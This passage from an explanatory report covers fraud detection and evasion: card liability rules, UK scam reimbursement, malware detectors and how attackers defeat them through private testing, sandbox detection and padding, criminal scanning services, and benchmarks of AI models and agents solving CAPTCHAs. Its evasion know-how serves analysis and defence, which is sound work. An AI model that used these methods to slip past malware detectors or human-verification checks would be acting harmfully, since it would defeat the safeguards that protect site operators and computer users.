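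The card networks dealt with this mismatch by moving the loss to whichever side had not adopted the chip. In the United States, from October 2015, if a thief used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a terminal that could read only stripes, the shop's side paid. This gave shops a reason to prevent the fraud, which they could do by replacing their terminals.

British losses from counterfeit cards have mostly fallen since 2008, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. They dropped from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Much of what remains comes from criminals who copy a card's magnetic stripe and use the forgery in countries that still accept stripe cards.

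Chips don't protect remote purchases, and Hayashi found that remote fraud rose after chips were introduced. Remote fraud made up 71% of British card fraud losses in 2025. In the EEA, remote payments accounted for 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of card fraud, and their fraud rate was 13 times that of in-person payments. Fraud also moves to foreign merchants. In the *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* from AusPayNet, Australia's payments industry body, online purchases from overseas merchants account for 52% of fraud on Australian cards but only 3% of card spending.

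### Strong customer authentication

Since 2020, EU rules have required *strong customer authentication* for many electronic payments. The payer must provide two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), or a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). For remote payments, the authentication code works only for one amount and one recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to buy something else.

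The rules allow exemptions that rely on both labels and liability. A payment provider with a low measured fraud rate may skip the check on remote payments of up to €500 that it scores as low-risk. If it does, it becomes liable for unauthorised payments. A provider that scores payments badly therefore loses money and may also lose the exemption.

Within the EEA, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it in 2024. The result is more convincing because providers are supposed to exempt the safer payments, which would otherwise be expected to have less fraud. However, the unauthenticated group also includes payments outside the rules, some of which may be riskier for other reasons. When the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require authentication, the fraud rate was 17 times the domestic one. Missing authentication can't explain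 all of that gap, because even authenticated payments had more fraud when they went outside the EEA.

The EBA (2025) credits the requirement with helping to reduce fraud, but the published figures start in 2022, after the rules took effect, so they can't show how large the reduction was. The scoring behind the low-risk exemption did not work especially well. In 2024, remote card payments exempted this way had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, only slightly below the 0.091% average for all remote card payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters may be targeting payments that are likely to qualify for an exemption.

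Criminals have also got past the check itself by tricking people into reading out the one-time passcodes that banks send. They then use a code to make a purchase or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. Remote card fraud in Britain reached a record 3.2 million cases in 2025, but the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025. UK Finance credits the extra checks with the drop.

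### Fraud rates and total losses

Worldwide card fraud losses came to $33.41 billion in 2024, according to the Nilson Report (2026), a trade publication. A Nilson release, reprinted by Mammoth Times as *Global Card Fraud Losses at 33 Billion* (2026), gives the rate as 6.43 cents per $100. The table compares this with the British and European figures.

| Source and cards covered | Fraud per 100 spent | Total losses |
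|---|---|---|
| UK Finance, UK cards | 8.4p in 2016; 5.7p in 2025 | £618m in 2016; £595m in 2025 |
| EBA and ECB, EEA cards | 2.6 cents in early 2022; 3.1 cents in late 2024 | €1.3bn in 2024 |
| Mammoth Times, worldwide | 6.58¢ in 2023; 6.43¢ in 2024 | $33.4bn in 2024 |

The levels are not strictly comparable. Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Worldwide 2024* (2025), for example, divides losses by a total that includes cash withdrawals, while the European rate covers card payments alone. The trends are more informative. Britain's fraud rate fell by about a third in nine years, but its total losses barely changed because people spent much more on their cards. Meanwhile, the number of cases doubled, from 1.8 million to 3.8 million, as thieves took smaller amounts from more cards.

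By value, card fraud in these places has been small and fairly stable, although the European rate rose during 2022 and was still higher at the end of 2024 than at the start of the series. These figures leave out the genuine purchases that issuers declined, so they don't show whether issuers kept losses low with a tolerable false positive rate.

The United States doesn't fit well with the idea that liability keeps fraud low. Federal law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so companies bear most of the cost. Yet in 2024 the country accounted for 26% of the world's card volume and 42% of its card fraud losses. It lost about 10 cents per $100, twice the rate elsewhere. One possible reason is that American shops usually bear the loss on online purchases, while issuers decide whether to approve them. Protecting cardholders was not enough to bring the American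 rate down to the European level.

### When the victim makes the payment

In an *authorised push payment* scam, a criminal persuades someone to send a bank transfer, perhaps for a car that doesn't exist or a fake investment. British victims lost £576 million this way in 2025, almost as much as thieves took through card fraud.

When a scammer persuades a customer to send money, most of the features that reveal a stolen card are missing. The customer is using their own phone, passes the fingerprint check and wants to make the payment. The amounts may not stand out either, since romance scammers tend to ask for small sums at first and their victims make nearly ten payments on average. Banks can show warnings, but customers who trust the recipient often ignore them. Some banks have specialist staff who call the customer and try to talk them out of paying.

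Labels come late because victims first have to realise that they were scammed. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites data from Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, suggesting that people take up to 18 months on average to report an investment scam. Refundee's 594 cases may not be typical, but the delay is clearly far longer than for a strange charge on a card statement. By the time a victim reports the scam, the criminals can have emptied and abandoned the receiving account.

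Banks do better when they have something they can check at the time of payment. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, but the criminal supplies different account details. A service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account, which can expose the switch. Scams that redirect payments or impersonate a trusted organisation fell from over half of losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Losses to fake sellers, investments, romances and advance fees rose by 35% in 2025 alone, to £437 million. In those scams the name may match, because the victim intends to pay the criminal.

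Liability was unclear too. Victims of unauthorised card fraud in Britain usually get their money back. More than 98% of unauthorised cases are fully refunded, according to UK Finance research reported by FF News. People who had been tricked into sending the money themselves had no such protection when the consumer group Which? made a formal complaint in 2016. Many large banks later joined a voluntary refund scheme. In 2023 its members repaid 68% of their customers' scam losses, while most firms outside it repaid far less.

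Elsewhere in Europe, customers still bear most of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers. Their share in the EEA was about 85% in 2024, compared with 38% for card fraud. Transfers have a much lower fraud rate than cards, at 0.001% of the value sent. That seems to count against the liability condition, although the value sent includes huge routine payments between companies, which scammers seldom reach. The trend fits the condition better, since fraudulent transfers grew by 24% in 2024, to €2.5 billion, while card fraud grew by 4%.

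### What the UK reimbursement rules changed

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people who fall for these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. They may refuse to refund customers who were not careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable, and may deduct up to £100. The rules cover transfers within Britain, but not payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

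Splitting the cost changed the incentives most for receiving banks. They could best see the accounts that criminals used to collect the money, but had rarely paid for the losses. In the threshold formula, their *L* rose from almost nothing to half the payment. Many firms responded by monitoring incoming payments more closely, and one described the rules as "the main driver behind the investment".

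Frontier Economics, working for the regulator that introduced the rules, estimated that the monthly value of scams in the first year was 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. We would expect this pattern if the new costs drove the improvement, but firms with unusually high rates in one period also tend to have lower rates in the next, whatever the rules. The rules also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

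The share of losses that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Refunds could have encouraged customers to invent scams, which would have cost money and corrupted the labels. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as invented, although some suspected that more were false than they could prove.

UK Finance's figures show scam losses rising by 19% in 2025, but they are not directly comparable with Frontier's more encouraging ones. UK Finance counts each case when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counted scams by the date of payment. Many investment scams that victims reported in 2025 probably began before the new rules. Frontier also had to leave out scams that took more than six months to report, so it could not tell whether the rules had reduced investment scams, the largest category by value. Because labels for these scams arrive late, it is hard both to detect them and to find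 out whether a remedy works.

Some criminals may have moved to payments that the rules don't cover. Losses from scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, but they were already growing before the rules. The reforms also cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, not counting refunds. If the rules caused the entire rise in foreign scams, and if slowly reported scams fell as much as the others, the annual result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier thinks the true result is better, because scams would probably have increased without the rules.

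Banks complain that they now pay for frauds that start on other companies' services. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, 66% of scam cases begin online and another 17% through phone networks. UK Finance has an interest in making other companies share the cost, but online platforms can remove a fake advertisement before anyone sends money, whereas a bank sees only the payment. When UK Finance shared its intelligence with one large platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements.

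## Private testing by attackers, and the partial success of malware detection

A thief who wants to know whether a stolen card still works has to send a payment to the issuer, which can learn from the attempt. People who write malware (software made to harm or spy on a computer's user) can instead use *private testing*, which means trying variants against a copy of the detector without its owner learning of it. Antivirus companies sell their detectors to anyone, so a malware author can buy a copy, stop it from reporting back, and try new versions until one isn't flagged.

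A detector with a low miss rate can give little protection against attackers who test privately. Suppose it catches 98% of new variants of some malware. If an attacker releases variants untested, about 49 in 50 are caught, and each gives the antivirus company a sample to study. An attacker who tests first needs about 50 tries on average to find a variant that passes, and releases only that one. The detector then misses every copy until the company updates it, though its miss rate on untested variants is still 2%.

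### Why no program can detect every virus

A virus, in the strict sense, is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no detector can recognise every virus by examining its code. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a program *D* can read any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program *C* that first runs *D* on *C* itself. If *D* answers "virus", *C* does nothing. If *D* answers "not a virus", *C* infects other programs.
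3. If *D* answers "virus", *C* infects nothing, so *D* is wrong. If *D* answers "not a virus", *C* infects other programs, so *D* is wrong again.
4. *D* therefore cannot always be correct, which contradicts the first step.

The program *C* contains a copy of the detector and acts on its output. A malware author who buys an antivirus product and edits the malware until it passes does much the same by hand.

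The theorem still leaves defenders useful options. Cohen noted that a defender can detect any particular virus, for instance by looking for a line of code that it always contains, although the attacker can then change that line. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, adds that the proof guarantees only that a detector will be wrong about some program. The detector could still be right nearly all the time, or it could catch every virus but also flag some harmless programs. A defender can also restrict what a program can do instead of predicting what it will do, for example by letting it write only to a temporary copy of the user's files.

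Cohen and Evans differ on whether watching a program's behaviour avoids the problem. Cohen thought it did not, because a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, may properly produce a new version of itself, and whether a particular run is an attack depends on the input. Evans sees no theoretical barrier to a perfect detector that watches programs run and stops malicious actions, if someone could define "malicious" precisely enough. That would be hard, because legitimate programs also do most of what malware does, such as opening files and contacting servers.

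### Signatures and malware that changes its form

The simplest antivirus check looks for *signatures*, sequences of bytes that analysts have found in known malware. It takes hundredths of a second, according to *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026), and companies still use it as a first layer, together with lists of files they know to be harmless.

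A signature can't catch malware that nobody has analysed, and a malware author can change a program's bytes without changing what it does. Cohen had already sketched a virus that inserted random, meaningless statements each time it copied itself, so its copies looked different from one another. Criminals now buy "crypting" software to disguise finished programs.

Writing signatures by hand is also slow. An experienced analyst needs hours to weeks to study one file in detail, according to *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026). By then, most of a malicious program's runs may already have happened. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied recordings of programs running on the computers of one antivirus company's customers. For the average malicious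 program, 67% of the recorded runs took place within 24 hours of the first.

Labels for malware are therefore worse than labels for card fraud. A cardholder can recognise a strange charge without training, but the owner of an infected computer may notice nothing, and even experts disagree. In the same data, 27.7% of the programs in the test set were borderline cases, flagged by at least one antivirus engine but fewer than 20.

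### Sandboxes

Disguised malware still has to carry out its harmful actions when it runs. Antivirus companies therefore run suspicious files in a *sandbox*, an isolated and usually simulated computer that records what a program does, such as which files it opens and which other programs it starts.

Malware authors responded with programs that check where they are running and do nothing if they detect signs of a sandbox. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes three rounds of this contest. Malware first checked for traces of the software that simulates a computer, and defenders removed those traces. It then measured small differences in timing, and some defenders moved to real hardware. Later it checked for signs that a person had used the machine, such as browser history and personal files, and defenders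 began to fake those too.

Their own experiment suggests a fourth round. They found twelve traces of AI software present on three computers set up for AI work and absent from all seven sandboxes they tested. Faking these convincingly would take a lot of work, because the sandbox's owner would have to keep real AI tools installed and up to date. But malware that ran only where it found such tools would also fail to infect anyone who doesn't use them, so the trick may not be worth it for a criminal who wants to infect as many home computers as possible.

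### Machine-learned classifiers and how they decay

A classifier trained on many harmless and malicious files can recognise a variant that matches no signature. The classifier uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. Kaya and colleagues note that such detectors routinely catch over 99% of malware in laboratory tests, with very few false positives, and that whole antivirus products do the same in industry tests.

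Some laboratory scores are too high because of how researchers divide their data. If they shuffle several years of samples and train on a random half, the training data includes later relatives of the malware in the test set. Under the TESSERACT recommendations, researchers train only on earlier samples, test on later ones, and keep the share of malware realistic. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) follow these rules in *REPLICANT*, their work on Android phones, where malware makes up about 10% of the samples. They warn that ignoring the rules can inflate results substantially. Classifiers tested in time order get worse as the samples get newer. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance fell by more than 50% in two years.

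Part of the decay comes from ordinary drift, since legitimate software changes too. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) examined 224,965 Android apps and found that 85% of the distinct features in the test period had never occurred in the year of training data. Detectors of this type usually keep a fixed list of features, so they cannot use new ones. New features can't fully explain the decay, though, because a typical list of 10,000 features covered only 28% of the median app's features even in the training year, and 27% afterwards.

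Attackers often evade malware detectors by padding malware with harmless code, much as good-word attacks on spam filters pad spam with innocent words. Suppose a detector adds 5 points for a suspicious feature, subtracts 1 for each harmless feature, and flags any app that scores above 2. An app with one suspicious feature scores 5, but adding three harmless features lowers its score to 2, so it passes.

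Herzog and colleagues built a detector in which additions can never lower the score. In simplified terms, it keeps the strongest evidence of each kind instead of adding everything up, so the 5 points remain however much harmless code the attacker adds. None of the five families of attack they tested got past it by adding content, even when the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked. Earlier designs with this guarantee caught noticeably less malware, but this one largely avoided that loss. An attacker would gain nothing by testing additions against such a detector in private. Removing or disguising the suspicious code might still work, but Herzog and colleagues did not test those methods.

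McFadden and colleagues show that an attacker can often evade a malware detector by seeing only whether it labels each app malicious. Their program learns to alter Android malware by practising on a substitute detector, then tries the altered apps on the real target. Across seven detectors, it succeeded 78.8% of the time on average. This weakens the case for protecting a detector by keeping it secret, because what the program learned on the substitute carried over to the target. Training detectors on the program's attacks cut its success to below 17%, even when it had full access to the detector, but the protection weakened when the attacker could make kinds of alteration that the training had not covered.

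### Scanning services and cloud lookups

Malware authors have paid for private testing, which is the most direct evidence that they value it. Testing a file against every major antivirus product is tedious for one person, so criminal scanning services did it in a single step. Legitimate scanning services share uploaded files with antivirus companies, but Scan4You, which opened in 2009, promised not to.

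Scan4You had at least thousands of users at its height, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. One customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from a retailer's shops. Another built Scan4You's checks directly into Citadel, a toolkit the customer was developing, which infected more than 11 million computers. These cases show that serious criminals ran such tests, but not how much less damage the malware would have done without them.

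The tests were very cheap. Scan4You charged $30 a month for 100,000 scans, or 15 cents for a scan bought individually, according to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*. At the monthly rate, the 50 tries in the example above would cost about a cent and a half, and the 62,000 test messages that Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed would fit within one month's allowance. Trend Micro, an antivirus company that helped the FBI with the case, estimates that Scan4You earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, which is little compared with what its customers could steal.

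Antivirus companies can make testing less private by keeping part of the detector on their own servers. In a *cloud lookup*, the product on the customer's computer sends a file's fingerprint or a web address to the company's server, which returns any information the company has about it. Attackers can't run this part of the detector on their own computers, and the company sees every query, as an AI company does when it runs its safeguards on its own servers.

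Trend Micro benefited from the tests that Scan4You's customers ran on web addresses, but not from those they ran on files. Scan4You's operators had switched off the reports that antivirus products send to their makers about scanned files. But they also let customers check whether security companies had listed their web addresses as dangerous, and those checks went to Trend Micro's servers. According to Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted*, the company watched the checks from 2012. Malware authors usually checked their addresses just before starting a campaign, so in many cases Trend Micro could block an address before anyone used it. The company has an interest in telling this story and doesn't say how many campaigns it stopped.

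Scan4You closed in 2017 after the arrest of two suspects. Trend Micro saw no large rise in address checks from the main remaining competitor and concluded that most customers had stopped using such services. It could not have seen customers who moved to a service that never contacted Trend Micro's servers, or who built their own.

The trade survived anyway. In May 2025 police took down AVCheck, which the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the world's largest services of this kind. American authorities working with the Dutch and Finnish police seized four domains that offered scanning and crypting tools. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas' *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, investigators had made undercover purchases and linked the services to known ransomware groups, which lock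 a victim's files and demand payment. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that Dutch authorities announced the arrest of AVCheck's suspected operator in January 2026. Such closures probably hurt beginners most, because a skilled group can buy the antivirus products and set up its own tests. Trend Micro thinks some of the public services began as in-house tools for such testing.

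### Watching behaviour on the customer's computer

If a program passes the earlier checks, the antivirus product can still watch it run. This *behaviour monitoring* looks at the same kinds of action as a sandbox, but on the customer's real machine, where malware has to act to achieve anything. Kaya and colleagues tested how well classifiers detect malware this way, using about a million recordings of programs on Windows computers in more than 100 countries. They set the false positive rate to 1% throughout.

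| Where the training recordings came from | Where the test recordings came from | Share of malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Customers' computers | about 17% |
| Customers' computers | Customers' computers | about 49% |

Two things explain much of the drop. First, behaviour monitoring gets the hard cases, because signatures and file classifiers have already dealt with the easy ones. When the researchers adjusted the sandbox test to contain a similar mix of malware, the share caught fell from 95% to about 60%. Second, programs behave differently in a sandbox. Malware that recognises a sandbox stops early and leaves a very short recording, so the classifiers learned to treat short recordings as a sign of malware. They lost that clue on customers' machines, where the malware kept running.

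Better training methods raised the two low figures only to 22% and 52%. The recordings date from 2018 and the classifiers were research models, so today's commercial products may do better. But the researchers chose the best settings by their test results, which would inflate the scores.

An antivirus product can stop most malware even if its last layer, behaviour monitoring, has a catch rate of 49%. If the earlier layers stop 95 of 100 malicious programs and the monitor catches half of the remaining five, two or three go undetected. But the monitor catches the others only after they have started running, and it also flags some harmless programs. In the test set of about 400 malicious and 8,100 harmless programs, a detector with these error rates would flag roughly 200 malicious programs and 80 harmless ones.

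The layers can also weaken one another. Makers of commercial products keep their designs secret, so Ponte and colleagues built their own detector with signatures, a file classifier and a sandbox. Letting the early layers settle more cases saved a lot of computing time and reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary malware. It also helped attackers, because the slower and more thorough check never ran if the file classifier labeled a program harmless. Attackers who knew more about the system evaded it more often.

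### Malware written by AI

Language models can write new malware variants at almost no cost, just as scanning services made it cheap to test them. In *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to write malicious scripts for PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. They gave the models descriptions of real malware, ran the resulting scripts in a sandbox, and compared them with the original malware.

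The text of the scripts often differed from that of the real malware, which is a problem for signatures, but their behaviour was much closer. In the median case, both scripts triggered 84.5% of the suspicious events that either one triggered, and in 48.4% of cases they triggered exactly the same events. This suggests that AI-written variants should be less of a problem for behaviour monitors than for signatures. However, the descriptions listed the malware's operations step by step, so a model that followed them would produce similar behaviour. The experiment did not test whether a model could reach the same goal by different steps.

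Some malware now uses a language model after it has infected a computer. Pianese and colleagues list LAMEHUG, which uses an open model to generate commands while it runs, and PROMPTFLUX, which requests scripts from a model to evade antivirus software. Sui and colleagues mention HONESTCUE, which gets code from Google's Gemini model and runs it in memory. A scan of the original file can't find commands that the model hasn't written yet. But malware that depends on a company's model has to contact that company, which can notice the requests and cut off the account.

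### Code signing and app stores

The defences described so far let a program run unless something looks wrong. The maker of an operating system can instead block any program that nobody has approved, much as a browser's maker can decide what extensions may do.

With *code signing*, a developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a program to show who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show that the program is harmless, and criminals can steal an honest company's key. But attackers who sign malware risk losing the use of that key, because the operating system's maker can stop trusting it.

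App stores also review apps before publishing them. Developers submit each app under an account, and the store keeps a copy even if it rejects the app, so an attacker can't test the review without showing the malware to the store. The attacker can still test against ordinary antivirus products privately first, and can write an app that behaves well until the review is over. Google Play reviews its apps, but some of the 224,965 apps that Herzog and colleagues collected from it were malware.

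In the early 2000s, worms that spread by themselves infected huge numbers of Windows computers. Nothing comparable has happened on iPhones, which with few exceptions run only software that Apple has checked. It is hard to say how much Apple's review contributed, because phones also keep each app away from other apps' data and install security updates quickly. Windows has also had fewer such outbreaks since then, even though its users can still install programs from almost anywhere.

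### Intrusions without malware

Attackers can avoid malware detectors by logging in with a stolen password and using the tools already on the system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that 82% of the intrusions and other attacks it detected in 2025 involved no malware. Raff and colleagues, some of whom work for CrowdStrike, write that less than 20% of attempted breaches used malware, but this may well be the same finding, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

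This is probably displacement in part, since a stolen password is most attractive when malware is likely to be caught. But a vendor's share of detections can't establish that. Suppose a company detects 400 attacks with malware and 600 without in one year, then 400 with and 1,800 without a few years later. The malware-free share rises from 60% to 82%, even though the number of malware attacks hasn't changed. CrowdStrike's data also comes mainly from businesses that pay for its products, and home users may face a different mix of attacks.

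A detector that judges files has nothing to examine when an intruder signs in as an employee. The defender has to decide quickly whether the employee's account is being used unusually. CrowdStrike estimates that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to a second system, and the fastest it saw took 27 seconds.

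## Signals that machines can imitate, and the decline of CAPTCHAs

A *durable signal* is a trait that evaders cannot drop without losing what they are after. A malware author can disguise a file, but the program still has to do its harm on somebody's computer. Scammers, likewise, must at some point give the victim a way to pay, such as a link, an account number or a cryptocurrency address, however they word their messages. A defender can expect a durable signal to still be there next year, but it does not guarantee an accurate detector. Scammers can postpone the payment step to a later message, and honest businesses also ask for money.

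CAPTCHAs rely on the opposite kind of signal. The original ones asked visitors to type distorted letters, because bots (programs that use websites automatically) were bad at reading them. Misreading letters doesn't help a bot's owner get email accounts or concert tickets, so if the owner finds better reading software, they can remove the signal without giving up anything they want.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

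In 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own universities. Each of the two finished with over 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 proposal by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, gave this as one reason to want a test that most people pass and current programs fail. Yahoo was already using one of the group's designs to stop bots from opening email accounts.

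The inventors of the CAPTCHA admitted that nobody can prove programs will fail the test, since the human brain can be seen as a program that passes it. They relied instead on AI researchers agreeing that a problem was hard for now. They also wanted the test's code to be public, so that its security would not depend on a secret. Public code would let an attacker practise on the test in private.

Von Ahn and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA is useful whether or not a program can pass it. If no program can, websites can use it to tell people from bots. If one can, somebody has solved a useful problem in AI. But progress in computer vision does little to help a website full of fake accounts.

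They also showed that repeating the test can widen a small gap between people and programs. If a program passes 10% of the time and people pass 90% of the time, requiring two passes in a row lowers the program's rate to 1% and people's to 81%. A longer series that allows an occasional mistake lets more people pass. Repetition helps only while people do better than programs. If programs pass 96% of the time and people 80%, requiring three passes in a row admits 88% of the programs and 51% of the people.

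### Solving software and paid workers

For several years, websites stayed ahead of software built to solve CAPTCHAs. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested a program written to solve puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a popular CAPTCHA service. It solved 30% of the puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, compared with 75% to 90% for people. reCAPTCHA then changed its puzzles again, and the program's author had not caught up by the 2010 study.

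Motoyama and colleagues thought that CAPTCHAs reversed the usual roles in spam and malware, where the attacker produces new variants and the defender has the harder job of recognising them. With CAPTCHAs, the website produces new puzzles and the attacker has to recognise what is in them. They supposed that a solver with 30% accuracy would cost $10,000 to write. Human workers would solve puzzles for 50 cents per thousand, so the solver would have to attempt over 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper. A careful website operator would notice the change in the site's success rates and replace the puzzle long before that. They added that a technological breakthrough could change this.

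This history is some evidence against the idea that defenders need a durable signal. The ability to read letters was never a durable sign that a user was human, yet websites held off bots for years because changing the puzzle took them less time and effort than rewriting the solvers took attackers.

Bot owners could also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so it mattered less whether software could. Solving services sent each puzzle to someone in a low-wage country, who typed the answer. Wages fell from as much as $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, and customers commonly paid $2 per thousand. The median answer took 14 seconds, and most services got 86% to 89% of answers right. A solved CAPTCHA shows that a person read the puzzle, but that person may be working for the bot's owner.

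At $2 per thousand CAPTCHAs and 87% accuracy, a correct answer cost about 0.23 cents. The pharmacy spammers that Kanich and colleagues studied typically earned around $4 per million messages, so a spammer could recover the cost of a new email account's CAPTCHA after sending about 575 messages.

### Solvers catch up with people

Google researchers built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs. In December 2013 they reported that it could also transcribe the hardest category of text in reCAPTCHA, Google's own test, with 99.8% accuracy (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013, *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). Much as the 2003 argument predicted, the program that defeated the test was also useful for other work.

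Google released its next version, reCAPTCHA v2, in 2014. Visitors tick a box, and those who seem suspicious must also select every square containing, say, a bus in a grid of photographs. In 2016, researchers' software solved about 70% of these puzzles. Google then changed the puzzles enough to defeat most earlier solvers, according to *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021), which describes a new solver that succeeded 83.25% of the time. The solver in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, 2024) solved 100%.

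By 2023, programs were often better at CAPTCHAs than people. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that people were right 50% to 85% of the time, while bots in published attacks scored 85% to 100%. Bots were also faster on every type except reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, where the times were similar. The people and the bots worked on different puzzles, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a website could no longer count on people to do better than bots over a series of puzzles.

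### General AI models

Each of those solvers handled one kind of puzzle, so a website could defeat it by switching to another. General AI models weaken that defence because they don't need a new solver for each kind of puzzle. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented Halligan, which uses a general model to turn any visual puzzle into a search. The model works out from the instructions what a solution would look like, then searches the possible moves for one that fits. Halligan solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. It also solved 70.6% of the unfamiliar puzzles that the researchers received by joining human solving services for 30 days.

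Halligan cost 2.4 cents per puzzle, or about $40 per thousand correct answers, which is far more than workers charged in 2010. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) avoided that cost by running two free image models on an ordinary laptop. The models solved only 58% of one type of reCAPTCHA puzzle and 43.5% of another, but they passed 92.6% of 500 real sessions because a visitor who fails one puzzle can try more. The researchers used a new browser each time, with no history or Google login, so a good reputation could not explain the result.

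AI agents that operate a browser have done less well. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* describes 75 trials on Google's demonstration page, in which agents were told to try up to five puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. GPT-5 often reasoned for so long that the puzzle expired. Roundtable sells a competing way to verify people and argues that CAPTCHAs are obsolete, but these results do little to support that claim.

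An attacker can also train a model to solve CAPTCHAs. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected puzzles from 2,095 websites, sorted them into 18 categories, and weighted each by how often a visitor would meet it. They trained a small model on artificial puzzles, and it beat the best closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 9.4 percentage points. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) raised another small model's score on 20 puzzle types from 11.4% to 71.7%, which was higher than the three closed models they tested but below the 94.1% that people scored.

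In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) studied what makes puzzles hard for agents. They gave eight general models ten kinds of puzzle in a *closed loop*, where the model sees the page, clicks or drags, sees the result and continues. They then added distracting material to the page, made some puzzles harder, or checked whether the clicks and drags fitted a plausible way of solving the puzzle. The table gives average success rates for three of the models.

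| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean page | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Distracting page | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzles (five kinds) | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Clicks and drags checked (eight kinds) | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

A clumsy drag, which the last row might suggest websites should watch for, is no more durable a sign of a bot than a misread letter, because a bot's owner loses nothing by smoothing it out. Plesner and colleagues gave their bot realistic mouse movements, and it went undetected, according to The Decoder's *Google's reCAPTCHA is no match for new AI system*.

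Scores also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 90% of puzzles on clean pages, scored between 2.8% and 25.9% on the five sets of puzzles in the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026).

The newest models still trail people on puzzles designed to exploit the models' weaknesses. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) consider the existing collections of puzzles largely solved, so in *TuringSpace* they present 125 new tasks that require spatial reasoning, such as moving a sofa round a corner. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon solved 57.9%. Three of the researchers, who had not worked on the tasks, solved 94.1%. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2% on one of the three versions of the test.

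Repetition helps less here than the 2003 calculation suggests. If a website required three correct answers to the same kind of task, people would pass 84.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 58.4%. The gap would grow from 20 percentage points to about 26, but people would need around 100 seconds instead of 33. The model would pass only 41% of the time if its mistakes were independent, but they aren't, because it can do some kinds of task reliably and others hardly at all.

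The new puzzles may not stay hard either. A website has to generate fresh puzzles with a program, and an attacker with a similar program can generate training examples. Ding and colleagues trained a small open model on 55,000 solved examples, which raised its score from 1.6% to 33.1%, slightly above that of the best open model they had tested, a far larger one.

Older CAPTCHA designs can also still be hard for models. *DarKnight* (2026) found that most general open models read 22% to 46% of the heavily distorted text puzzles from one set of dark-web sites, and that Claude Opus 5 read fewer than half. But several open models read more than 80% of less heavily defended text puzzles.

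### From "is this a person?" to "is this visitor trusted?"

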